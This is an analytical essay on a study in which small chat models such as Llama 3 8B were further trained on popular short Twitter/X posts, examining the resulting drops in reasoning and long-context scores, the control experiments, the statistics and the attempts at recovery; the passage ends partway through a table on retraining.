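The proportion of bad text can be much higher in continued training. The 4chan experiment stopped at 25%, and its best results came at about 10%. Shuffled documents made up two-thirds of one mixture and junk biographies seven-eighths of another, but in both cases the model could still learn from the rest. A developer who trains a model only on tweets gives it no other text to learn from. The model may have enough capacity for both tweets and careful reasoning, but pretraining pushes it to keep them separate because mixing them up raises its loss on the good text. Without good text in the training data, the loss doesn't penalize that mistake.

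The order of training also matters. Li and colleagues trained their models on toxic text first and applied the treatment to reduce toxicity afterwards. A chat model that is further trained on tweets has already had its instruction tuning, so nothing later corrects the tweets' effect unless the developer adds another round. A clearer representation of toxicity also helps only if someone uses it to suppress toxicity. Without treatment, the models trained on 4chan were more toxic.

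How strongly the last training text affects a model depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models strongly overfit to the last part of their training data if the rate stayed constant or fell only tenfold, but not if it fell steadily to zero. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated text in the last 10% of training improved the score when the rate stayed high and then dropped quickly, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined gradually. Order may matter less in pretraining, where good and bad text are both present throughout. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of data order on training stability shrink as models get larger.

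Continued training normally raises the learning rate again after pretraining has lowered it, and the evidence is mixed on whether this increases the effect of the new text. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained small models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions after a large amount of web text. Starting a second learning-rate schedule for the new text would have required 2.8 to 9.9 times as much of it to match the results of a single schedule for both stages. So a restart may reduce how much the model learns from the new text, but this doesn't show that it protects what the model already knew.

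The absence of good text is probably the most important difference. Kotha and Liang found that mixing in old data, the usual precaution against forgetting, also helped the model learn the new material, making that material up to 1.87 times as effective when they restarted the schedule. The benefit was greatest when the new material had been absent from pretraining and disappeared when three-quarters of it had been included. Mixing ordinary text with tweets could help preserve the model's other abilities, but it might also help the model learn to write like a popular tweet.

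## What happened when chat models were trained further on popular short posts?

Chat models that continued training on popular short tweets, with no ordinary text mixed in, got worse at science questions and at finding information in long texts. On Xing and colleagues' main reasoning test, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% after training on popular short tweets and 72.1% after training on long, unpopular ones. The gap for the other three models was about 4 to 7 percentage points.

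### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues started with one million public Twitter/X posts from 2021 to 2023 and removed every post with characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. This excluded posts in most other languages and any English post with an emoji.

The researchers treat junk as content that maximises engagement "in a trivial manner", and they turned this idea into two rules. The first rule produces the popular-short and long-unpopular sets. It bases its popularity count on the reactions that X named when it published its recommendation algorithm in 2023. Its length limit comes from marketing research that found shorter tweets get more engagement. In the researchers' own data, however, length and popularity barely correlated (r below 0.1).

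In the latest version of the paper, the researchers give this as a reason to use both criteria. A post can be popular because its author is famous, and a short post can be so empty that nobody reacts to it. They hoped that requiring both popularity and shortness would select posts that are easy to consume and that people responded to.

The set of long, unpopular posts isn't necessarily good writing. Ordinary accounts could post at most 280 characters in those years, which is about 70 tokens of plain English. Unless it came from a paying subscriber with a higher limit, a post of more than 100 tokens probably contains many links, hashtags or account names, which break into many tokens.

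For the second rule, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label posts as junk or high-quality based on their content, regardless of reactions. Their prompt defines junk as conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam, misinformation, very brief posts without substance, and lifestyle posts that show off success or exotic holidays. A high-quality post is accurate and well sourced, gives a thoughtful analysis, or teaches the reader something.

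Three graduate students labelled a random sample of posts by hand, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs for 76% of the posts (107 of 141, based on counts in an earlier draft by Xing and colleagues). Even labelling every post high-quality would have matched the students a little over 60% of the time. The students disagreed with about 30% of GPT-4o-mini's junk labels. Mislabelled posts make the two sets more alike, so the experiment may understate the effect of text that really is low-quality.

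GPT-4o-mini was more likely to label longer posts high-quality (r = 0.46), partly because the prompt treats extreme brevity as a fault. Popularity had almost no correlation with the label, so selecting popular posts is not the same as selecting badly written ones, at least by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

### How the researchers trained the models

The supply of long, unpopular posts limited each corpus to about 1.22 million tokens, or around 900,000 words.

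The published figures for the popular-short set are not quite consistent. At fewer than 30 tokens per post, 1.22 million tokens require more than 42,000 posts. But if 2.84% of a million posts have a popularity above 500, only 28,400 posts qualify, even before the length limit is applied. The percentage may come from a different sample, the pool may have been larger than a million, or the popular-short set may contain repeats.

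The popular-short set has about as varied a vocabulary as the long-unpopular set. Its ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens is 0.035, compared with 0.033 for the long-unpopular set, so repeated memes and catchphrases probably don't explain the results.

For each definition of junk, the researchers made five mixtures of equal size, with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% junk, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training adjusted all the model's parameters to predict the next token of the tweets. It made three passes through each mixture, in batches of eight examples, with a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵ and then declined.

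Xing and colleagues then trained each copy on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Continued training on either kind of tweet had made Llama worse at following instructions, so without this step a low score could just mean that the model no longer answered in the required format. They say on their project page that they used the same instruction tuning for every model to keep the format consistent.

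The "before" scores also come from a model that had this extra instruction tuning, not from Llama 3 as Meta released it. On the harder science questions, the "before" model scored 47.5% without written reasoning, while an appendix table lists 53.2% for what appears to be the released model. The Alpaca examples alone seem to have lowered the score by about 6 points. Comparing the popular-short copy with the long-unpopular copy avoids this problem, because both went through the same steps.

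The four models were Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions. All four are small and old compared with the best models of late 2026.

### The two tests

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions written for school exams. In one question, George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and the model has to choose which skin surface will produce the most heat: dry palms, wet palms, or palms covered with oil or lotion. Answering takes two steps, since friction produces the heat and dry skin has the most friction.

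The ARC questions come in an Easy and a Challenge set. Xing and colleagues had the models answer both sets directly. They also ran the Challenge set with chain of thought, adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. One table in the paper mistakenly describes ARC as visual puzzles on grids, which belong to a different benchmark with the same initials.

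RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, here 4,096 tokens. One of its 13 tasks is variable tracking. Statements such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" are scattered through irrelevant text, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. The task needs no outside knowledge, only the ability to keep track of what is in the text.

### Results for Llama 3 8B

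| Test | Before | After long-unpopular set | After popular-short set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| RULER | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |

With chain of thought, the copy trained on popular short posts answered 671 of the 1,172 Challenge questions correctly, about 174 fewer than the copy trained on long unpopular posts. Compared with the model before this training, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with the popular short posts and by 5 with the long unpopular ones, so about a quarter of the drop also occurred without popular posts.

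Most of the damage on ARC appeared only when the model had to write out its reasoning. Chain of thought raised Llama's score on the Challenge set by about 30 points before training, by 26 after training on long, unpopular posts, and by only 16 after training on short, popular ones. When the model answered directly, the two trained copies differed by less than 5 points.

Results also varied widely between RULER tasks, which the average does not show. After training on the popular-short set, Llama still found a single fact hidden in a long text every time in one of the simplest tasks. But its score fell from 91.8 to 52.3 for picking out the most common words in a long list, and from 98.3 to 22.4 for variable tracking. So the model could still process a text of this length, but it often failed when it had to collect several items from it.

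The next table shows how Llama's results without chain of thought varied with the share of junk in the mixture. The rest of each mixture came from the matching control set, which consisted of long, unpopular posts under the first definition of junk and posts that GPT-4o-mini had labelled high-quality under the second.

| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge, popular-short | RULER, popular-short | ARC-Challenge, judged junk | RULER, judged junk |
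|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.2 | 89.7 | 47.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 46.2 | 89.7 | 47.4 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 80.0 | 47.7 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 44.5 | 79.0 | 47.9 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 41.6 | 71.0 | 42.6 | 86.2 |

Scores generally fell as the share of popular short posts rose, but unevenly. A mixture with 20% of them did no more harm than one with none. RULER scores then fell by about 10 points between 20% and 50%, hardly changed up to 80%, and fell by another 8 points at 100%, when no long posts remained. The first version of the paper, which used a looser control set, reported chain-of-thought scores of 74.9, 73.4, 68.2, 67.2 and 57.2 at shares of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. More than half of that drop came between 80% and 100%.

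Under the second definition, nearly all the harm appeared when the share of junk rose from 80% to 100%. Llama's chain-of-thought score was 67.7% after training only on posts judged junk, but 77.6%, about the same as before training, when a fifth of the text was high-quality. Its RULER score was 86.2 with only junk and 92.9 with the mix. This fits the evidence from pretraining that a model can tolerate a lot of bad text if it also gets some good text.

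Some of the difference in recovery between the models trained on popular short posts and those trained on badly written ones may come from the quality of the control text added to each mixture. Adding 20% control text to the popular short posts raised RULER only to 79.0, but that text consisted of long tweets that nobody had liked. The researchers instead mixed the badly written posts with text that a model had picked for accuracy and clear reasoning. Training only on this high-quality text left RULER at 93.8, while training only on the long, unpopular tweets lowered it to 89.7. The weaker recovery therefore doesn't by itself show that popular short posts are more harmful than badly written ones.

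### Results for the other models

All four models did worse after the popular-short set than after the long-unpopular set, on both tests:

| Model | ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, long-unpopular | Same test, popular-short | RULER, long-unpopular | RULER, popular-short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
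| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Llama's ARC score fell more than twice as much as any other model's, so quoting only the Llama result exaggerates the typical effect. On RULER, the smallest model's score fell slightly more than Llama's.

The models look more alike if we compare the relative increase in errors. Llama made 53% more errors after the popular-short set than after the long-unpopular set, Qwen2.5 7B made 38% more and Qwen3 4B made 40% more. The two larger Qwen models made fewer errors to start with, so a similar relative increase is a smaller drop in points. The smallest model is better compared with guessing, which would score about 25%. It went from 13 points above that level to 6, so it lost about half of the ability the test could detect.

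Xing and colleagues describe Qwen3 4B as the least sensitive of the four models and suggest that differences in pretraining may explain this. It lost less than one point on RULER, but its score on ARC-Easy fell from 75% to 52% when it answered directly, a far larger drop than Llama's on the same test. When 20% of the training mixture was long, unpopular text, it scored 77%. Such a sudden change on easy questions looks more like a problem with giving the answer than a loss of scientific knowledge, especially as the model still got 86% of the harder questions right with chain of thought.

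The researchers also trained one much larger model, Llama 3 70B, on the popular-short set. When it answered directly, its score fell from 57.8% to 52.7% on ARC-Challenge and from 82.4% to 80.1% on ARC-Easy. The ARC-Challenge drop was almost as large as the 8B model's, but the ARC-Easy drop was less than a third as large. The paper gives no comparison with the long-unpopular set for this model, so some of the drop may come from continued training of any kind.

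Small differences in these tables are weak evidence, because the main results appear to come from a single training run for each mixture. An appendix table gives different scores for the same recipe, such as 72.1% instead of 70.2% for Llama on ARC-Easy after the popular-short set, so two runs can probably differ by a point or two. Variation of that size can't explain Llama's 15-point drop, but it makes the exact size of a 4-point drop uncertain.

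### What the effect size means with four models

Xing and colleagues summarise the declines in reasoning and long-context ability as a Hedges' g above 0.3. For the comparison between the two sets,

g = J · (m_unpopular − m_popular) / s

where each m is the average score of the four models after training on that set, and s is the standard deviation of the scores between models. J is the correction for small samples, which is 0.87 for two groups of four.

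On ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, the averages are 72.1 and 64.6, and s is about 25. This gives 7.5/25 = 0.30 before the correction and 0.26 after it, slightly less than the researchers' figure. Without chain of thought, the same questions give about 0.5, and RULER gives about 0.55.

The value of g depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Qwen2.5 0.5B scores far below the others on ARC, which makes s large. Without it, the average drop would be almost the same (7.8 points instead of 7.5), but g would rise from 0.26 to about 0.47. A g of 0.3 is therefore a poor guide to how serious the harm was.

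The formula also treats the two groups as unrelated, although they contain the same four models. The drops in the individual models, which were 14.9, 6.7, 4.5 and 3.9 points, are more informative. If the popular-short set were equally likely to help or harm a model, all four would get worse one time in sixteen. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average drop runs from about −0.6 to 15.6 points. These results suggest that the harm is general, but four models are too few to establish how large it would be in another model.

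### How small the dose was

Counting all three passes through the corpus, the models trained on 3.66 million tokens of tweets, less than a millionth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3. Training Llama 3 8B on them took about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual estimate, which a single modern AI chip can do in well under an hour.

Most of the drop in Llama's RULER score came in the first pass over the training data, which brought it down to 72.3. A company that updates a model on recent posts would probably use far more text but also mix in other data.

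Nine novels' worth of tweets can hardly have replaced much of what a model learned from trillions of tokens, so it seems more likely that the training changed how the model uses what it knows. The loss of most of the benefit from chain of thought supports this explanation. But small updates can still do lasting damage, and we can't infer from the amount of training data how easy that damage is to undo.

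### Publication history

Xing and colleagues first posted the paper on 15 October 2025, under the title *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, and submitted it to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They posted a revision in April 2026. The paper was accepted at COLM 2026, another conference, according to Texas A&M's *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026).

The claims became more cautious as the paper was revised. The title now ends with "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X". In the first abstract, the researchers called data quality "a causal driver of LLM capability decay", but in the revised one they say only that social effects of data "could be" such a driver. They also warn against applying the results to all social media. The latest version adds control runs on ordinary web text and on randomly chosen tweets, which help narrow down the cause.

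The first version also dated the posts to 2010 and allowed control posts a popularity of up to 500, whereas the latest version dates the posts to 2021 to 2023 and limits control posts to a popularity of zero. Texas A&M still gave the old date and threshold in October 2026, and The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* also gives 2010. That date was implausible because Twitter posts in 2010 could have at most 140 characters, so hardly any could have reached 100 tokens.

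The revision also reduced the main result, the gap between the two sets, from 17.7 to 14.9 points, because Llama's chain-of-thought score after training on the control set went from 74.9% to 72.1%. No independent group appears to have published a replication, so the evidence for all of these effects comes from one team and one collection of tweets.

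## Was the cause popularity, brevity or further training of any kind?

Popularity, brevity and further training of any kind probably all contributed, but by different amounts on different tests. When Llama 3 8B had to write out its reasoning, popular posts did clearly more damage than ordinary tweets, though about half of the total drop also appeared after training on clean web pages. On tests with long texts, most of the damage also appeared after training on random tweets. These conclusions rest on one model and mostly on single training runs.

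### Popularity and length separately

Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with each criterion alone. For popularity, they compared posts that had more than 500 reactions with posts that had none, whatever their length. For length, they compared posts under 30 tokens with posts over 100, whatever their popularity. The table shows how many points lower Llama scored when trained on popular posts instead of unpopular ones, and on short posts instead of long ones.

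| Posts selected by | ARC-Challenge with chain of thought | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity alone | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Length alone | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| Both | 14.9 | 18.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, popularity is "a better indicator" of the harm than length. That is true of ARC, but length made the bigger difference on RULER.

Brevity can't explain the popularity result. The published shares of posts and tokens imply that posts with more than 500 reactions are about 10% longer, on average, than posts with none. If short text were the only problem, the popular posts should have done slightly less harm.

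If popularity and brevity acted independently, selecting by both would have lowered the ARC score by 26.6 points and the RULER score by 30.6, far more than it did. So there is no sensible way to split the 14.9 points into a share for popularity and a share for brevity. Among short posts, requiring popularity lowered the ARC score from 65.2 to 57.2. Among popular posts, requiring brevity raised it from 54.1 to 57.2, although a difference of three points could be chance.

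Xing and colleagues respond to the objection that the popular-short set mixes popularity with brevity. They say that only the two together capture what they mean by engaging content, for the reasons given in the previous section. They concede that length may partly measure how much information a post carries, in which case their rule doesn't ignore meaning altogether. Their defence of the definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether popularity or brevity did the damage. That matters for a developer who filters posts by likes alone, with no length limit.

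### Web pages and random tweets as controls

A gap between two extremes doesn't show whether one set did harm or the other was unusually harmless. The latest version of the paper adds two training runs that help distinguish these possibilities. One used C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, and the other used tweets the researchers sampled at random. Both had the same number of tokens and the same instruction tuning as the original runs.

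| Llama's further training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 47.5 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| C4 web pages | 76.0 | 45.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Long-unpopular set | 75.6 | 46.2 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Random tweets | 71.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Popular-short set | 70.2 | 41.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

With chain of thought, the model's score fell 20 points from its starting value after training on the popular-short set and 10.6 points after training on C4. The popular-short set therefore lowered the score by 9.4 points more than C4 did, not 14.9. Some of the loss comes from this training recipe, whatever the text. Other recipes can avoid that loss, since other researchers continued training models on recent web pages with almost no change in average test scores, as the first section described.

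At this small dose, random tweets did no more damage to written reasoning on this test than C4, a set of cleaned web pages. Popular short tweets lowered the score by another 9.6 points.

On RULER, by contrast, C4 lowered the score by 3.6 points, random tweets by 17.5 and the popular-short set by 22.9. The popular-short set therefore lowered it by about 19 points more than C4 did, and about 14 of those points were also lost with random tweets. Most of the effect also appeared with random tweets on ARC when the model answered directly. They came within 0.7 points of the popular-short set on the Challenge questions and within 1.7 on the Easy ones.

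Xing and colleagues take the random-tweet result as evidence that the damage doesn't depend on choosing extreme posts, and that it could also occur in a model trained on an unfiltered scrape of Twitter/X. That reading is fair, and it may worry developers more than the original claim. But the result also weakens the case that engagement causes the damage, because most posts in a random sample have few or no reactions.

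Strangely, the long-unpopular set did better than C4 on chain of thought, by 5.5 points. If text quality decided the outcome, unpopular long tweets should not have beaten filtered web pages. The researchers mention general drift from further training, which explains why training on C4 does harm but not why it does more harm than training on those tweets. The 9.4-point gap is not necessarily the true effect either, because it depends on a control whose behavior nobody has explained.

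### Which side of each comparison moved

The random tweets can also serve as a reference point for the popularity and length tests. Each cell below gives Llama's ARC-Challenge score with chain of thought, followed by its RULER score.

| Length of posts | No reactions | Any number of reactions | More than 500 reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 tokens | 72.1 / 89.7 | 75.2 / 90.1 | — |
| Any length | 70.7 / 83.9 | 66.8 / 76.4 | 54.1 / 70.2 |
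| Under 30 tokens | — | 65.2 / 73.2 | 57.2 / 71.0 |

In the middle row, average length hardly changes from left to right. On ARC, Llama scored 12.7 points lower after training on popular posts than on random tweets, and 3.9 points higher after training on posts with no reactions. So most of the popularity gap on ARC comes from the drop after popular posts. The gap on RULER splits more evenly, with Llama scoring 6.2 points lower than with random tweets after popular posts and 7.5 points higher after posts with no reactions.

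In the middle column, where only length varies, the gap arises more because unusually long posts protected the model than because short ones damaged it. Compared with training on random tweets, training on short posts lowered scores by 1.6 points on ARC and 3.2 on RULER, while training on long posts raised them by 8.4 and 13.7. Half of all tweets are already short, so training only on short ones changes little.

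The comparison between popular posts and random tweets is the most relevant one for a developer who already plans to train on tweets and is considering a filter based on likes. The 12.7-point loss on ARC is the best evidence in the paper that popularity matters. The researchers reported the runs behind this figure separately and did not compare them themselves.

The top row fits this account less well. Llama scored 75.2 on ARC when long posts could have any number of reactions, and 72.1 when they had to have none. In the first version of the experiment, where Xing and colleagues allowed control posts up to 500 reactions, it scored 74.9. If each additional reaction meant that a post was worse training text, excluding posts with reactions should have raised the score. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. But posts with a few reactions may also be better training text than posts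 with none, and the harm may begin only with very popular posts.

### Training settings and model size

The learning rate made a large difference. Xing and colleagues repeated the training at ten times their usual rate of 10⁻⁵ and at a tenth of it. For these runs, they report ARC-Challenge results with direct answers, not with chain of thought.

| Learning rate | ARC-Challenge, long-unpopular | ARC-Challenge, popular-short | RULER, long-unpopular | RULER, popular-short |
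|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 37.0 | 25.2 | 40.3 | 11.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 46.2 | 41.6 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50.4 | 46.3 | 91.9 | 87.6 |

At the highest rate, even the control's RULER score fell by more than half from the starting 93.9, and the popular-short copy did no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge. Neither model would be usable in practice. At the lowest rate, the RULER gap shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the ARC gap barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.1. The long-unpopular copy scored about three points above the model that had no further training.

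A lower learning rate also means the model learns less from the tweets. The researchers report that the training loss started at 4.57 and fell to 3.03 at the lowest rate and 2.20 at the highest. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 1% to 5% at the lowest rate and 11% at the highest. The lowest rate achieved about two-thirds of the highest rate's improvement in loss, with a small fraction of the damage. Some of the extra improvement at the highest rate may be memorisation, since the model went through the same posts three times.

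The number of passes mattered much less. After one pass, the popular-short copy was already 19.4 points behind the control on RULER and 3.3 behind on ARC-Challenge. After three passes, the gaps were 18.7 and 4.6. Xing and colleagues argue that this early drop shows the cause isn't simply overfitting or forgetting. They are probably right about overfitting to repeated text, but forgetting can happen within one pass.

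Llama 3 70B had no control run, so its 5-point drop on ARC-Challenge doesn't help identify the cause. In the 8B model, C4 accounted for 2.3 of the 5.9 points lost on the same test.

### Repetition in the two sets

The two sets use about equally varied vocabulary, as the previous section noted, but whole posts recur more often in the control.

Xing and colleagues looked for exact copies and for near-duplicates, which they identified by comparing five-character sequences. If A and B are the sets of such sequences in two posts, their similarity is

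J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of sequences that they share divided by the number that occur in either. At a threshold of 0.85, near-duplicates made up 20.6% of the long-unpopular set and 5.7% of the popular-short set. Exact duplicates made up 14.1% and 5.1%.

The researchers conclude that duplication can't explain the gap, since it would push the results the other way. That is right if repetition harms a model, but less clear if repetition makes the control text affect the model less. Once a model can predict a repeated post, that post causes only small further changes to its parameters. In the experiment with invented biographies, junk did no harm when it kept describing the same 1,000 people. The duplicates in the long-unpopular set may have protected the model in the same way, which could partly explain why that set did better than C4. An easy check would be to replace the duplicates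 in both sets with new posts and train again.

### Differences that remain

Topic is the most obvious remaining difference between popular and unpopular posts. People react to some subjects more than others, but Xing and colleagues did not sort posts by subject. They say their analysis can't isolate the effects of particular kinds of content, such as misinformation or conspiracy theories. The popular-short set is also more negative in tone. They call tone a potential mediator, meaning a possible link between popularity and harm, but did not test it separately.

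The sets probably also come from different authors. The popular posts may come largely from celebrities, news outlets and brands, while posts with no reactions will more often come from small accounts, including automated ones. The high duplication rate suggests that some of the posts with no reactions are spam, and the long ones probably contain many links and account names. Spam could make the control worse as training text or, if it is repetitive, less disruptive, so it could widen or narrow the measured gap.

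Short and long posts also differ in how many training steps they produce. In the example training file that Xing and colleagues released with their code, each post is a separate training sequence, rather than being joined with others into one long sequence (called packing), and the model updates its parameters after every eight sequences. Without packing, 1.22 million tokens of short posts would produce more than three times as many updates as the same number of tokens in long posts, and the average post lengths in the data suggest five or six times as many. Training on short posts would also never require the model to connect words more than 30 tokens apart.

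The released file may not match the reported runs, because it sets a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ where the paper gives 10⁻⁵. Anyone who uses the file unchanged should expect the much larger drops in the table above. But if the researchers did train without packing, the number of updates alone is unlikely to explain the results. One pass through the popular-short set takes at least 5,200 updates, and three passes through the long-unpopular set take at most 4,600. Llama scored 72.3 on RULER after the first and 89.7 after the second, a far larger gap than this difference in updates would suggest. Tripling the updates on the popular-short set lowered its score by only another 1.3 points. The popularity-only comparison avoids most of this problem, since popular and unpopular posts are similar in length.

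Chance is the last difference to consider, and it has two sources. One is the choice of test questions. If two models answer a share p₁ and p₂ of n questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error of the difference between scores of 57.2% and 66.6% on 1,172 questions is 2.0 points. The 9.4-point gap between the popular-short set and C4 is more than four times as large, so chance in the selection of questions is very unlikely to explain it. The 3.1-point gap between all popular posts and short popular posts could be due to chance.

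The other source of variation is the training run, since the same text can produce a somewhat different model if it arrives in a different order. The formula doesn't include this, and the released collection contains only one model per setting, so it doesn't show how large the variation is. If single runs typically varied by 2 points, the difference between two of them would vary by about 2.8. A gap of 9.4 would still stand out, but the difference between two gaps, such as 16.6 points for popularity and 14.9 for both criteria, would be too small to stand out.

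### An experiment that could isolate popularity

A model trained on tweets never receives their like counts. Popularity can affect it only through features of the text that popular posts tend to share, such as subject, tone or style. An experiment that matched posts on every such feature would find no effect, because it would be comparing identical text. A useful experiment would match posts only on features that could provide a mundane explanation, such as length, and test whether popular posts still do more harm.

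The data for this exist. The posts in the experiment come from *twitter100m_tweets*, a public dataset of 88,084,332 posts that includes each post's author, its date, and separate counts of replies, retweets, likes and quotes. A companion dataset, enryu43's *twitter100m_users*, gives the follower count and verified status of 145,842 accounts. If the two datasets cover the same accounts, the average is about 600 posts per account.

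A researcher could pair posts by the same author that are on the same topic, nearly the same length and from the same few months, with links in both or neither. One post in each pair would be among the author's most popular and the other among the least popular. After removing duplicates, the researcher would train one copy of a model on the popular posts and another on the unpopular posts, with equal numbers of posts, tokens and updates. A third copy trained on C4 and a fourth on random tweets would show how much of any decline comes from further training itself.

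Matching on topic is debatable. If popular posts do harm because they are mostly about subjects such as celebrity feuds, a topic-matched experiment would miss the harm that filtering by likes would do in practice. Running the comparison with and without topic matching would separate the effect of topic from the other effects of selecting popular posts.

Filling the two empty cells in the grid, long popular posts and short unpopular ones, would also help by making it possible to measure the effect of popularity at each length. Long popular posts are rare, which may be why nobody has tried this. If length and popularity are unrelated, only about 370 in a million posts have more than 100 tokens and more than 500 reactions. But the full dataset should contain about 32,000 such posts before any language filter. That is over 3 million tokens, more than twice the size of the popular-short set.

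Each copy would need several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs approximately

n = 16σ²/δ²

runs per set, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 2 points, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 8 runs per set, while an effect as large as 10 points would show up in almost any pair of runs. At well under an hour of chip time to train on the tweets each time, cost is no obstacle for an academic group.

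## Is the ability to reason lost, and can it be restored?

Llama 3 8B can probably still do some of the reasoning it stopped doing after training on popular short tweets. It gave most of its wrong answers without writing out any reasoning, and a little instruction tuning brought back much of its skill with long texts. Ten times as much tuning barely improved its written reasoning, but that tuning was too weak to show that the loss is permanent.

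Lower scores could mean that the model can no longer reason or only that it has stopped writing out its reasoning. If it can no longer reason, it should make mistakes even when it writes down every step. If it has only stopped writing the steps, its scores should return to their earlier level once it writes them again, and they should not fall on tests that need no written steps. But Llama's scores did fall on such tests, by about 6 points on ARC-Challenge with direct answers and 23 on RULER. Skipped steps therefore can't explain the whole decline, though they could still account for most of the 20-point drop with chain of thought.

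### How the answers went wrong

Xing and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge into five types. They illustrate the types with a multiple-choice question about why a student comparing hand soaps changes only one variable, the soap. The right answer is B, that this makes the results more reliable.

| Failure | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | Answers with no reasoning | "The answer is A." |
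| No plan | Reasons without first breaking the problem into steps | Mentions changing all the variables at once, then answers A |
| Skipped steps | Starts a plan but leaves part of it out | Considers changing several variables, writes "Then step 2" and answers A |
| Wrong logic | Makes a plan that doesn't fit the question | Sets out to find ways to kill bacteria |
| Factual error | Makes a false claim | Claims that confounding happens only with human participants |

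The researchers group no thinking, no plan and skipped steps together as thought-skipping. They had GPT-4o-mini label each wrong answer, and compared the copy of Llama trained on the popular-short set with a copy trained on short posts of any popularity. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Failure | Short posts, any popularity | Popular-short set |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 120 (29.8%) | 375 (74.8%) |
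| No plan | 144 (35.9%) | 53 (10.6%) |
| Skipped steps | 2 (0.5%) | 6 (1.2%) |
| Wrong logic | 2 (0.5%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Factual error | 134 (33.3%) | 59 (11.8%) |
| All failures | 402 | 501 |

The popular-short copy made 99 more errors in total. Wrong answers with no reasoning rose by 255, while other errors fell by 156. Xing and colleagues conclude that short text alone doesn't explain the effect, and that adding popularity makes the model more likely to leave out its reasoning.

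The labels may not be reliable enough for that conclusion. In their main analysis, the researchers report a "no thinking" share of 84% for the popular-short copy, not 74.8%, and above 70% for every other model, including the one never trained on tweets. The 29.8% for short posts is far below all of these. Training on short tweets is unlikely to have made a model reason more than it did before, so the labelling probably differed between the two analyses.

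The counts also cover only wrong answers, so they leave out the questions where the model skipped its reasoning and still answered correctly. How many of these there were makes a big difference to the conclusion. If the model got 42% right when it wrote no reasoning, which is its score for direct answers, then it skipped the reasoning on about 640 of the 1,172 questions and got 76% right on the rest, almost the same as its overall score before training. On that assumption, the ability to reason is intact. But the score for direct answers may come from a different test format, and the model might do better than 42% when it can see the options and name a letter. If it got 60% right without reasoning, it got only 46% right with reasoning, which would be a serious loss of ability. Labelling the correct answers for skipped reasoning as well would settle this, and it needs no new training.

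### Asking the model to correct its answers

Xing and colleagues directly tested whether the model could still reason if prompted to. A critic checked each answer for the five failures, a short program turned the results into written criticism, and the model revised its answer. The critic was the damaged model itself in one version and GPT-4o-mini in the other.

Self-criticism reduced thought-skipping but increased the total number of errors. This is some evidence of lost ability, since the model wrote more reasoning and still did worse. But poor self-criticism can also add errors by rejecting correct answers. Running the same procedure on the model before it was trained on the tweets would show how much of the increase comes from self-criticism in general.

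With GPT-4o-mini as critic, errors fell over several rounds, and after six, thought-skipping was close to its level before training on the tweets. For an early draft, the researchers tried only one round, which recovered just 1.1 points, and they concluded that the damage wasn't superficial.

The success with GPT-4o-mini's criticism doesn't show that the ability to reason survived either. The criticism asks only for step-by-step thinking when reasoning is missing, but it describes any factual or logical error GPT-4o-mini finds, so the damaged model receives a stronger model's knowledge along with the request to reason. Repeated criticism also helps on a multiple-choice test because it prompts the model to try another option. A cleaner experiment would pass on only the request for reasoning, or start the answer with "Step 1:" and let the model continue.

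### Retraining the model

Xing and colleagues measured Llama both before and after the instruction tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples that followed the tweets:

| Test | Popular-short, before tuning | Popular-short, after tuning | Long-unpopular, before tuning | Long-unpopular, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 65.3 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, direct answers | 36.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
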